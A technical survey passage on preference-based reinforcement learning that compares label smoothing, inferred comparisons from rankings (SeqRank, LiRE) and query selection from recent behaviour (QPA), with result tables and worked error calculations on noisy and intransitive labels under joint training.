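In 2021 Lee and colleagues added label smoothing to PEBBLE on Walker, with 500 comparisons and a judge who flipped 10% of the labels. They found only marginal gains over five runs and concluded that smoothing was not effective against corrupted labels.

Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, with 30% of the labels flipped and between 1,000 and 80,000 comparisons, depending on the task. They compared smoothing with three other ways of handling wrong labels and with their own method, RIME. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs, using true return for the first two tasks and percentage success rate for the others.

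| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 8.6 ± 4.8 |
| With label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 27.8 ± 21.0 | 4.2 ± 2.3 |
| With mean absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71.2 ± 31.0 | 17.8 ± 26.9 |
| With truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36.0 ± 35.2 | 20.2 ± 31.4 |
| With adaptive denoising | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74.1 ± 20.9 | 37.6 ± 26.1 |
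| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80.0 ± 27.7 | 58.5 ± 42.0 |

On Walker, smoothing scored 6 points lower than plain PEBBLE. With five runs per method, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{157^2 + 172^2}{5}} \approx 104$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from about −250 to +230. It gives no evidence of harm or benefit, but it is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The differences on Quadruped and Button Press are also well within one standard error. On Hammer, the already low success rate was half as high with smoothing. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence because there were so few runs and it is the largest of four differences.

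The Quadruped result is more informative. Mean absolute error, a loss equal to the distance between the label and the predicted probability, raised the score by 121 on this task, so the experiment could detect a large improvement. Smoothing did not produce one, and the interval for its effect runs from about −60 to +45.

The shapes of the losses may explain this. When the model gives the labelled clip a probability of 0.01, a smoothed label still pushes the gap with a strength of 0.94. The push is about 0.01 under mean absolute error and 0.04 under truncated cross-entropy, which keeps only the first four terms of a series for the usual loss. Under both losses, a label has little effect when the model gives it a very low probability. Adaptive denoising drops the comparisons with the largest losses, and RIME filters out suspicious labels and reverses the most suspicious ones. All four methods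 had higher averages than PEBBLE on every task, although many of the differences are small compared with the spread.

These experiments do not show that smoothing works offline and fails online, because neither group reported how smoothing affected accuracy on a fixed set of the same clips. The averages calculated earlier suggest that, with 30% of the labels flipped and thousands of comparisons, smoothing would do little on a fixed set too.

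### SEER's gains

Bai and colleagues report better results with SEER, but the method does more than soften labels. It also cautiously estimates the future reward that follows each action, using only actions in the agent's stored experience, and penalises the policy for deviating from the actions with high estimates. This policy regulariser is meant to stop the agent from choosing untried actions because their estimated values are unrealistically high.

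In online training with an error-free simulated judge, SEER beat PEBBLE, SURF and a third method on most tasks. On Cheetah, it reached 96% of the best performance with 100 comparisons. For continuous control, SEER also builds on TD3, while PEBBLE uses SAC, so its advantage over PEBBLE may have several causes.

Bai and colleagues used human comparisons in the offline setting. Each row of the table averages results over four datasets. The plain reward network is a standard baseline without SEER's additions.

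| Datasets | Plain reward network | Best competing preference method | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 |

These comparisons test the whole method, and Bai and colleagues give no separate offline result for smoothing. Their ablation varies the strength of smoothing during joint training. They report that smoothing helped, that too much of it hurt, and that less smoothing worked better on harder tasks, but they show only learning curves. Strong smoothing may have hurt because it removed useful reward differences, though the ablation does not measure those differences.

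The gains do not contradict the null results. SEER's online judge made no errors, so smoothing could not have helped by reducing the effect of flipped labels. It may instead have limited overfitting to a small number of correct labels, since several of the tasks used only 100 to 300 comparisons. SEER's policy regulariser may also have offset some of the harm from smoothing, but testing this would require comparing smoothing with and without the regulariser on the same tasks.

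### Labels that change with the model

Uniform smoothing never changes which clip a label favours. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) developed a method that can, *Iterative Data Smoothing*. After each pass over the data, it mixes every label with the model's latest prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta P_{t+1}$$

In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7. If the label favours A but the model gives A a probability of 0.2, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which slightly favours B. Uniform smoothing would have made it 0.95.

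The method is meant for datasets that cover some options much better than others. Zhu and colleagues give an example of three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The judge has a 27% chance of preferring the third option in that single comparison. If that happens, training on hard labels pushes the third option's score up without limit, and the policy chooses it. Uniform smoothing would still leave the third option's score 2.94 above the first's.

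With a suitable β, Iterative Data Smoothing moves the single comparison's label towards 0.5 before the model has fitted it, because one comparison barely changes the scores in each pass. The 1,000 comparisons change the scores quickly, so the model fits them while their labels are still close to the judge's answers.

Softening the labels works only for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified continuous version of the process stops changing only when the reward gap is zero and every label is 0.5, so even well-supported preferences would eventually fade. Their accuracy guarantee applies to a period when the scores have adjusted but the labels have barely moved. In their neural-network experiments, they used validation data to choose when to stop.

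Those experiments used human comparisons of chatbot replies, relabelled by a reward model with 6 billion parameters that served as the true objective. With ordinary training, smaller reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, but with Iterative Data Smoothing their test loss kept falling. The true reward also kept rising for policies trained on the smoothed reward models, whereas policies trained on the ordinary ones began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps.

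Zhu and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained, so they did not test joint training. If labels were softened in PEBBLE's loop, which reuses early comparisons in many updates, three passes at β = 0.7 would reduce the direct weight of the judge's original answer to 0.3³, or about 3%. The rest would come from the reward model's own earlier predictions, including any errors in them. A smaller β would slow this process.

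Wang and colleagues also let the softness vary, but they calculated it once, before training the final reward model. Each target is the probability implied by the average reward gap across their ten reward models. For about a quarter of the training labels, the reply the human had rejected scored higher on average, so the new target reversed the label. They also ranked held-out comparisons by this average gap and checked the human labels against GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels in the highest-ranked group and 16% in the lowest.

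Policies trained on the resulting reward model did better than ordinary RLHF on 100 harmful prompts, with 69 wins, 24 ties and 7 losses as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. On 100 prompts that tested helpfulness, they had 24 wins, 60 ties and 16 losses, a difference too small to show which was better. Reversing the least trusted labels without softening led to 66 wins and 10 losses on the harmful prompts, so soft labels may have added little there. The policy comparison did not include uniform smoothing.

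### Repeated rounds with language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model, on a logarithmic scale. Smoothing the labels in the DPO loss gives conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* credits to Mitchell (2023). Because the policy is also the reward model, limiting the reward gap between two responses also limits how far fitting that comparison can move the policy.

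That limit may not hold over repeated rounds. *AIPO* (2024) describes an iterative procedure that replaces the reference model with the latest policy each round. If the scaling coefficient is 1, a target of 0.95 lets one round multiply the odds of the preferred response by 19. The next round's gap is relative to the new reference, so that round can multiply the odds by 19 again. Three rounds that repeat the same preference could multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. This calculation assumes an extreme case, but it shows that smoothing within each round does not limit the total change.

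Doubtful pairs may also become more common when a model generates its own training data. *AIPO* measured an average similarity of 0.86 between the preferred and rejected responses in self-generated pairs, compared with 0.64 in an external dataset. A uniform target would treat many near-ties as clear preferences.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *CREAM*, a method for self-rewarding language models, which write responses, rank them and then train on their own rankings. CREAM compares the current model's rankings with those of the model from the previous round and turns their agreement into a number C. The loss is then

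$$C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(z) + (1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(1-z)$$

where z is the current model's label and 1 − z is the opposite label. Strong agreement keeps the target close to a hard label, and weak agreement softens it. The paper reports more consistent rewards and better-aligned models on several language benchmarks. This is evidence that adaptive softening can help over repeated rounds, but it does not show that a fixed amount would. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because two successive models can share the same mistake.

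Later work has changed other parts of the loop. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) focuses on making a model's internal reward signals agree with one another. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a loop that replaces binary labels with the difference between two responses' log-probabilities under the current model. This target distinguishes wide gaps from narrow ones, but it comes entirely from the probabilities the model already assigns. Neither paper tests whether ordinary label smoothing keeps its benefit from one round to the next.

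## Adding comparisons inferred from other comparisons

If a judge prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C, transitivity implies that the judge also prefers A to C. An algorithm can add that third comparison without querying the judge again. A mild form of this augmentation has improved policies under joint training. A stronger form, which yields many more comparisons, has worked well offline, but its developers did not test it under joint training.

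The inferred comparison adds no new information about the judge, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C. But it does make training push the scores of A and C apart harder. Suppose the model scores all three clips equally and the loss is a sum over comparisons. The two judged labels push A's score up by 0.5 and C's down by 0.5, and their pushes on B cancel. The inferred label pushes A's score up and C's down by another 0.5 each, so the two scores separate twice as fast.

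### How a few answers become many comparisons

Ordinary pairwise comparison draws two new clips for every question. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which reuses one clip from an earlier question, so N questions need N + 1 clips instead of 2N. SeqRank pairs each new clip with either the one drawn just before it (sequential comparison) or the best clip so far (root comparison).

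For example, suppose five clips with true totals of 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3 arrive in that order. Sequential comparison pairs 4 with 2, 2 with 1, 1 with 5, and 5 with 3. The first two answers imply that 4 beats 1, but the order reverses when 5 beats 1 and nothing more can be inferred, so four questions yield five comparisons. Root comparison pairs 4 with 2, 4 with 1, 4 with 5, and 5 with 3. Because 5 beats 4, it also beats 2 and 1, which makes six comparisons.

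Hwang and colleagues proved that, for clips in random order, sequential comparison yields about 1.39 comparisons per question on average. For root comparison the expected total is

$$2\left(N + 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N+1}\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which approaches two per question. A hundred questions yield about 139 comparisons with the sequential version and 192 with the root version.

LiRE, from Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the clips completely:

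1. Start a list with one clip.
2. Draw a new clip and ask the judge to compare it with a clip in the middle of the list.
3. If the new clip is better, repeat the search in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half. If the two are equal, put the new clip in the same group.
4. Continue with new clips until the list's budget of questions runs out.
5. Turn every pair in the list into a comparison, with a label of 0.5 for two clips from the same group.

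A list of m clips yields m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Placing the k-th clip takes at most log₂ k questions, rounded up. In the five-clip example, LiRE obtains all ten comparisons from six questions. A list of 32 clips takes at most 129 questions and yields 496 comparisons, but 129 independent questions would cover 258 different clips. By default, Choi and colleagues allow 100 questions per list, which was enough for about 47 clips and 1,130 comparisons in their experiments.

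Comparisons that share clips are worth less than independent ones. In Hwang and colleagues' bound, the gap between expected loss and training loss scales with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

where S is the number of comparisons and Δ is the largest number of other comparisons that any one of them depends on. Inference raises both. The bound shrinks at the same rate for root comparison as for ordinary pairs, and slightly more slowly for sequential comparison.

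### Sequential ranking under joint training

SeqRank improves policies online. Hwang and colleagues added it to MRN, an extension of PEBBLE, and trained the policy and reward model together with an error-free simulated judge. The table shows averages over ten runs, measured as true return for the first five tasks and percentage success rate for the others.

| Task | Questions | Ordinary pairs | Sequential | Root |
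|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 |
| Humanoid | 40,000 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 |
| Hopper | 4,000 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Door Open | 10,000 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 |
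| Window Open | 1,000 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 |

Root comparison had the highest average on all 11 tasks. It raised the average return on the locomotion tasks by 29% and the average success rate on the robot-arm tasks by 25%, although nearly two thirds of the locomotion gain came from Quadruped. Sequential comparison raised the average return by 10% and the average success rate by 1%. It did worse on Sweep Into, but the drop is well within the spread between runs.

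These gains may not come only from the inferred labels. Root comparison also changes which questions the judge answers, because the judge always sees the best clip so far. Separating the two effects would require a run with the same questions but without the inferred labels.

Hwang and colleagues also tested SeqRank on a physical robot arm that placed blocks, using a policy trained in simulation. With 800 labels, the reward model's accuracy was 75.8% for ordinary pairs, 80.9% for sequential comparison and 84.9% for root comparison. The policy's success rate rose with accuracy, from 34.4% to 41.0% to 50.5%. When five people each trained a Cheetah agent from scratch with 200 labels, root comparison beat ordinary pairs by 48% and sequential comparison by 39%.

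SeqRank starts a new chain at every labelling session, so it never infers a comparison between clips from different sessions. The number of comparisons therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions.

### Ranked lists on fixed data

LiRE's published gains are offline. Choi and colleagues collected recordings on eight Meta-world tasks from agents that were partway through training, because many older benchmarks reward a policy even when the reward model is wrong. LiRE also changes the preference formula, replacing the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry model with the sums themselves:

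$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R(A)}{R(A)+R(B)}$$

The table separates the two changes. It gives success rates with 500 questions, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry formula | LiRE's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| Ranked lists | 45.9% | 74.8% |

The lists alone added about 5 points with the usual formula and 21 with the new one. The gain with the usual formula was 18 points when training used 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300. Some of these gains may come from extra training, because if a pass covers every comparison once, a dataset 11 times as large gives the network about 11 times as many updates.

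Choi and colleagues ran SeqRank on the same recordings. With LiRE's formula, it averaged 61.8%, more than independent pairs but less than full lists, so SeqRank helped offline as well as online. On the two tasks where they varied list length, a single list built from all 500 questions did best. One author also labelled 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the usual formula, independent pairs reached 38%, SeqRank 41% and LiRE 78%.

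LiRE did less well in a later test by another group. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four other offline methods on 16 simulated tasks. LiRE had the highest average return on the Cheetah tasks, at 313 against 276 for the next best. It came last on Walker, fourth on Quadruped and third on a set of navigation tasks, although two of its competitors could choose their own questions. On two sets of human-labelled recordings of a robot hand, LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4, while another method scored about 75 on both. Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low scores there to its reliance on repeated clips. LiRE has to choose its own questions, and a finished set of comparisons may contain few clips that appear twice.

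Choi and colleagues did run one experiment under joint training, in which the new formula improved PEBBLE. It did not include ranked lists.

### Rankings and graphs in recent joint training

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) comes closest to testing quadratic growth under joint training. Its judge, a model that reads images and text, ranks several images of a robot's progress in each query. One version of the method splits each ranking into all its implied pairs and trains an ordinary reward model on them. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs of 728 queries each.

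| Images per query | Pairs per query | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 5 | 10 | 89 | 47 | 7 |

Ten times as many pairs did not reliably improve results. The drop on Button Press is about 1.9 standard errors, but this is weak evidence of harm because it is the largest of nine differences from the two-image baseline. A model fitted to each five-image ranking as a whole reached 26% on that task, but its advantage over the model trained on rankings split into pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop may also have occurred because the judge ranked five similar images less accurately than two.

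Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, use a graph to train a language model on several of its own answers to each prompt. An arrow runs from every answer to every worse one, and equally good answers have no arrow between them. Instead of a separate loss for each pair, every answer that beats at least one other contributes a single term:

$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\left(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}\right)$$

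Here, s is the answer's implicit reward, as in DPO. Ten ranked answers contribute nine terms, not 45. The method outperformed ordinary DPO on mathematics and programming benchmarks. It has no separate reward model, so these results do not show how inferred comparisons affect a reward model trained together with the policy.

### How often an inferred label is wrong

Suppose three clips, A, B and C, have a random true order, and a judge compares A with B and B with C, with an independent 10% chance of error each time. We can infer an answer for A and C by transitivity only if B wins one comparison and loses the other. The two ways this can happen are symmetric, so we need to consider only the answers "A over B" and "B over C".

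| True order, best first | Judge's errors | Probability of these answers | Inferred label "A over C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0.81 | Right |
| A, C, B | Second answer | 0.09 | Right |
| B, A, C | First answer | 0.09 | Right |
| B, C, A | First answer | 0.09 | Wrong |
| C, A, B | Second answer | 0.09 | Wrong |
| C, B, A | Both answers | 0.01 | Wrong |

The six orders are equally likely, so the inferred label is wrong with probability

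$$\frac{0.09+0.09+0.01}{0.81+4(0.09)+0.01} = \frac{0.19}{1.18} \approx 16\%$$

Asking the judge directly would give a wrong answer 10% of the time.

How often an inferred label is wrong depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the three clips are evenly spaced in quality, a judge with an average error rate of 10% is wrong about 14% of the time on neighbouring clips and 2.5% of the time on the best and worst. The same enumeration then gives an inferred label that is wrong about 6% of the time. Inference therefore amplifies careless mistakes much more than errors caused by uncertainty about close pairs.

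### When preferences go round in circles

A judge can also break transitivity without making a mistake. Suppose clip A shows a slow, upright walk, B is slightly faster and less upright than A, and C is slightly faster and less upright than B. A judge who ignores small differences in speed prefers A to B and B to C because of posture. But the difference in speed between A and C may be large enough that the judge prefers C to A. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* attributes such cycles to competing attributes and describes experiments in which Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles reflected real preferences, not noise.

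*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports a participant whose preferences formed a cycle. The participant preferred a budget split of 25, 50 and 25 to one of 42, 32 and 26, and preferred that to one of 25, 32 and 43, but then chose the third split over the first. Of the 76 participants, 69 made no such cycle.

Intransitivity rates vary with what is being compared. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of triples were intransitive when people compared motives, against 2.6% for age, height and weight. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* let students call two motives equally important and found an average of 4%. For AI judges of long written answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. None of these studies used clips of behaviour.

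Even a low rate affects a large share of inferred labels. In a cycle, any two answers form a chain that the third contradicts. In a consistent triple, two answers form a chain only if the clip they share is the middle one, which happens a third of the time. If a share c of triples is cyclic and there are no ties, the judge would contradict this share of the inferred labels:

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/3} = \frac{3c}{1+2c}$$

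At 8% the result is about 21%. Ordinary mistakes could explain many of these cycles, since a judge with fixed preferences who errs independently on 10% of comparisons produces cycles in 9% of triples. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from AI judges' preferences improved results on several tasks, which suggests that most of those cycles were noise.

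Another problem is that comparisons pooled from several judges can form a cycle even when each judge is consistent. If three people rank the clips A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that no Bradley-Terry reward model can fit such preferences.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity can fail even when labels contain no noise, and note that this also affects other methods with a single reward score. Ties from their own simulated judge are not transitive, because it labels two clips equal if their true totals differ by less than 12.5. It labels totals of 100 and 110 equal, and 110 and 120 equal, but rates 120 above 100. LiRE may still put all three clips in one group and label every pair a tie.

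### How a joint loop could turn the gain into a loss

One conjecture is that comparisons involving older clips could dominate the training set if a single list keeps growing while the policy learns. Suppose each of ten sessions adds 20 clips. Separate lists for each session would yield 1,900 comparisons, of which 190, or 10%, are between clips from the latest session. A single list would yield 19,900, and the same 190 would make up only 1%. Another 3,600 would compare the newest clips with older ones, which may be useful if the policy has not changed much. SeqRank avoids the problem by starting a new list each session. Choi and colleagues found that longer lists work better, but they used a fixed set of recordings.

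Inferred comparisons may also be too easy. In a chain of three, the gap between the inferred pair is the sum of the two judged gaps. If clip totals are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the judged pairs in a chain differ by 25 on average and the inferred pair by 50. Fitting many wide gaps could raise overall accuracy without helping the reward model rank the nearly equal clips that the current policy produces. This concern applies more to SeqRank, because the pairs in a complete list have the same mix of gaps as randomly chosen pairs. It is a conjecture, and the evidence so far gives it little support. SeqRank's policies improved, and in Choi and colleagues' offline plots for one task, LiRE's scores separated the better clips more clearly than scores learned from independent pairs.

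The remaining risk is that one wrong answer misplaces a clip and mislabels many comparisons. Inserting a clip into a list of 31 takes five questions. If the new clip is better than all the others but the judge gets the first question wrong, the clip ends up just below the middle, with the wrong label against 16 others. An error on the last question alone would affect only one label. If the judge gets 10% of questions wrong and the list is otherwise in the right order, an average of 3.1 of the 31 new labels are wrong. That is the same 10% rate as with direct questions, but the wrong labels come in clusters, and each cluster pushes one clip's score in one direction.

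Choi and colleagues tested this risk offline by flipping up to 30% of the judge's answers. LiRE's success rate fell less than the success rate with independent pairs, and on a lever-pulling task LiRE with 30% errors still beat independent pairs with none. The clusters may do more damage under joint training, where the policy can start to imitate a clip that the list ranks too highly, but this is a conjecture.

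## When the policy moves away from the clips that were compared

In joint training, old comparisons stay in the training set while the policy changes. The policy's next updates depend only on the reward model's scores for what the policy does now or is about to try. An augmentation can therefore make the reward model more accurate on most of its training data and still give the policy worse guidance. This mismatch between the training data and the policy's behavior is a form of distribution shift and one of the two main suspected causes of failure under joint training.

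### Where reward errors do harm

The reward model's loss is an average over stored comparisons, and an old comparison counts as much as a new one. The policy depends on a different average, taken over the steps it visits. Hu and colleagues make this precise with a simple bound. An agent like PEBBLE's estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward it can expect to follow, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount γ is slightly below 1. Let ε be the average size of the learned reward's error over the steps the current policy visits, and let α be the average error the agent makes when it estimates values from the learned reward. Then

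$$\text{average value error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The first term adds up the discounted reward errors, which are ε for the present step, γε for the next, γ²ε for the one after that, and so on. With γ at 0.99, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the sum is 100ε.

The bound includes reward errors only on steps that the current policy visits, and the average error over stored clips can understate these. Suppose that average is 0.02 per step and a tenth of the stored steps come from the current policy. If all the error falls on that tenth, ε is 0.2, and the first term is 20 instead of the 2 that the average would give.

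The bound is only an upper limit. If the reward model overrates every step by 0.2, the value error is just as large, but the ranking of actions stays the same and the policy need not suffer. The bound also leaves out behaviour that the policy hasn't tried. Suppose a reward model correctly scores nine familiar gaits at 5 but scores a tenth, untried gait at 6 when its true reward is 2. The average error over the ten gaits is only 0.4, but a policy that maximises predicted reward will pick the tenth and earn 2 instead of 5. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that optimisation favours behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, so a small average error can still produce a poor policy.

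Accuracy can mislead in the same way. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Comparisons | Share of the total | Accuracy before augmentation | Accuracy after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old clips | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Current clips | 10% | 75% | 65% |
| All clips | 100% | 79.5% | 85.7% |

Overall accuracy rises by 6.2 points while the policy gets a worse signal. Because old clips outnumber current ones nine to one, an 8-point gain on the old clips would raise overall accuracy unless accuracy on the current ones fell by at least 72 points. This ratio is realistic, since the B-Pref setting with ten sessions of 100 comparisons ends with 90% of its comparisons from earlier sessions. A random held-out sample of these comparisons has the same proportions, so it will show an improvement too.

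In offline training, the same rise in accuracy would be a better sign, because the policy learns from the recordings that supplied the comparisons, and many offline algorithms discourage actions that the recordings do not contain. Distribution shift can still occur, but the policy is less free to move away from the data.

### How augmentation can widen the gap

An augmentation gives old behaviour more weight if it creates more examples from old clips than from new ones. Cropping every comparison the same number of times keeps the shares of old and new comparisons the same, but pseudo-labelling can shift them towards old behaviour. SURF, for example, pairs unlabelled clips at random from stored experience. If the store holds 100 trajectories and only the latest ten resemble what the policy does now, both clips are current in about 1% of pairs, one is current in 18%, and neither in 81%. The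 confidence threshold probably reduces the 1% further, because two clips from the same policy tend to be too alike for a confident prediction.

Augmentations also assume that certain changes to a clip don't affect which clip is preferred, which may hold for early clips but not for later ones. Cropping, for instance, becomes riskier once a robot arm starts to succeed late in a clip. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 can fail similarly. Suppose a judge prefers the clip in which the robot's torso is higher. Early on, the robot lies at a height of 0.3 in one clip and stands at 1.2 in the other, and no factor in that range can reverse the order. Later, it walks at 1.1 in one clip and 1.2 in the other. If each clip gets its own factor, the better clip can shrink to 0.96 while the worse one grows to 1.32. This failure is only a possibility, and Park and colleagues found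 that such scaling helped on Walker.

Some augmentations can narrow the gap between the compared clips and the policy's behaviour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies and reward models jointly on nine video games, starting from recordings of human play. In one version, the algorithm paired each clip from the first labelling round with a random clip of human play and labelled the human clip as better. This added two comparisons for every one the judge had made in that round, and the human clips showed behaviour that the policy might not yet have reached. In Private Eye, agents trained on preferences did much worse than agents that only imitated the human player, except when the algorithm added these automatic labels.

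The rule that human play is better would not have held for every policy. In Enduro, a driving game, the trained agents outscored the human player in every version of the experiment, so automatic labels that kept ranking human play above the current policy's would have become wrong. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by applying the rule only to clips from the initial policy.

*PrefO2O* (2026) links pseudo-labels to distribution shift more directly. The method learns from preferences on some robot tasks and uses them to generate pseudo-labels for a new task, giving less weight to pairs that look unlike the original preferences. This weighting made the most difference on two target tasks, one that required a gait between standing and running, and one that required precise stacking, which the original lifting and placing tasks did not include. The paper attributes this to the agent more often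 entering regions where the original preferences were sparse and the pseudo-labels unreliable. That is the failure the distribution-shift argument predicts, although the evidence is a pattern in learning curves, and the shift is between sets of tasks as well as between earlier and later policies.

### Asking the judge about recent clips

Many algorithms select the pairs for the judge to label that should teach the reward model most, such as those on which several reward networks disagree. In practice this often does little better than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and Christiano and colleagues found that selection by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks. Hu and colleagues developed QPA to explain this. They suggest that the selected pairs may improve the reward model overall but often show behaviour that the current policy is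 unlikely to repeat, which they call query-policy misalignment.

They demonstrated this with a simple navigation task. An agent on a flat square starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most 1 unit in each direction per step. The true reward is the negative of its distance from the goal. They trained PEBBLE with only eight comparisons of five-step clips, one per session. All versions drew the first pair at random. After that, one kept choosing at random, another chose by disagreement, and a third chose from the agent's most recent behaviour.

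Hu and colleagues plotted several of the selected pairs over the area that the policy was visiting at the time. The first two versions usually selected pairs outside that area. The version that selected recent clips learned faster. Its reward model penalised detours more strongly and pointed the agent in the right direction, even though it did not reproduce the true reward. This suggests that a reward model can guide an agent well locally without being accurate everywhere, although eight comparisons on a flat square are a very small test.

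The full method makes two changes to PEBBLE besides adding cropping:

1. The judge labels random pairs from a small pool of recent trajectories. The pool holds ten trajectories on most tasks and 30 or 60 on the robot-arm tasks.
2. While labelling continues, half of the steps in each policy update come from the recent pool and half from the whole replay buffer. PEBBLE draws all of them from the whole buffer.

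The second change is included because α matters as well as ε. Accurate rewards for the agent's current behaviour help little if it seldom uses steps from that behaviour to update its value estimates.

To check the diagnosis on harder tasks, Hu and colleagues calculated how probable the labelled clips were under the current policy. On two Walker tasks and on Cheetah, the clips PEBBLE chose had low probability. Choosing only from recent trajectories substantially raised both that probability and the policy's true return. This result is the most direct evidence for their explanation, because they changed nothing else in PEBBLE.

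The next table compares PEBBLE with the complete method over five runs with an error-free judge. The first six rows give true return, and the last three give success rate as a percentage.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
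| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 404 ± 100 | 660 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA had a higher average than both PEBBLE and SURF in all 15 combinations of task and label budget that Hu and colleagues report. The gain is more than four standard errors on Walker walking, less than one on Quadruped walking, and far too small to distinguish from chance on the robot-arm tasks. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 labels from two people.

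When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer, performance on the locomotion tasks declined. The wider search, which they had thought might find clips with high reward, found them only by chance and used up labels. Performance also declined when they drew every step for the policy updates from the whole buffer. Using 80% recent steps worked about as well as using 50%.

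Favoring recent trajectories also has limits. QPA showed no improvement on Quadruped running with a pool of 50 trajectories, probably because the older ones no longer resembled the current policy's behavior. But a pool of five did not always beat a pool of ten. Clips from so few trajectories may be nearly identical, which would give the judge little basis for preferring one over another.

QPA supports the mechanism but doesn't test augmentation. It changes which pairs the judge labels, and every label in the main experiments is correct. Its results show that the source of the comparisons affects the policy, but they don't show that extra crops or pseudo-labels from old clips do harm. Recent clips also tend to show better behaviour than old ones because the policy is improving, so some of the gain may come from labels on better behaviour. Testing this would require good clips from a different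 policy.

### Freezing the reward model

Freezing the reward model prevents it from feeding new errors back into its own training, but the policy keeps changing, and the frozen model gets no new comparisons to correct it.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the labels at the start of training, with 700 simulated labels on each robotics task and 5,500 on each Atari game. They attribute the poor results to the changing distribution of states that the policy visited. For example, some Pong agents never learned to score. An untrained player misses the ball most of the time, so early clips probably differ mainly in whether the player loses a point. A reward model can learn from these clips to penalize losing points but learn little about what wins them. Collecting labels throughout training lets the judge compare clips of long rallies with clips of winning shots.

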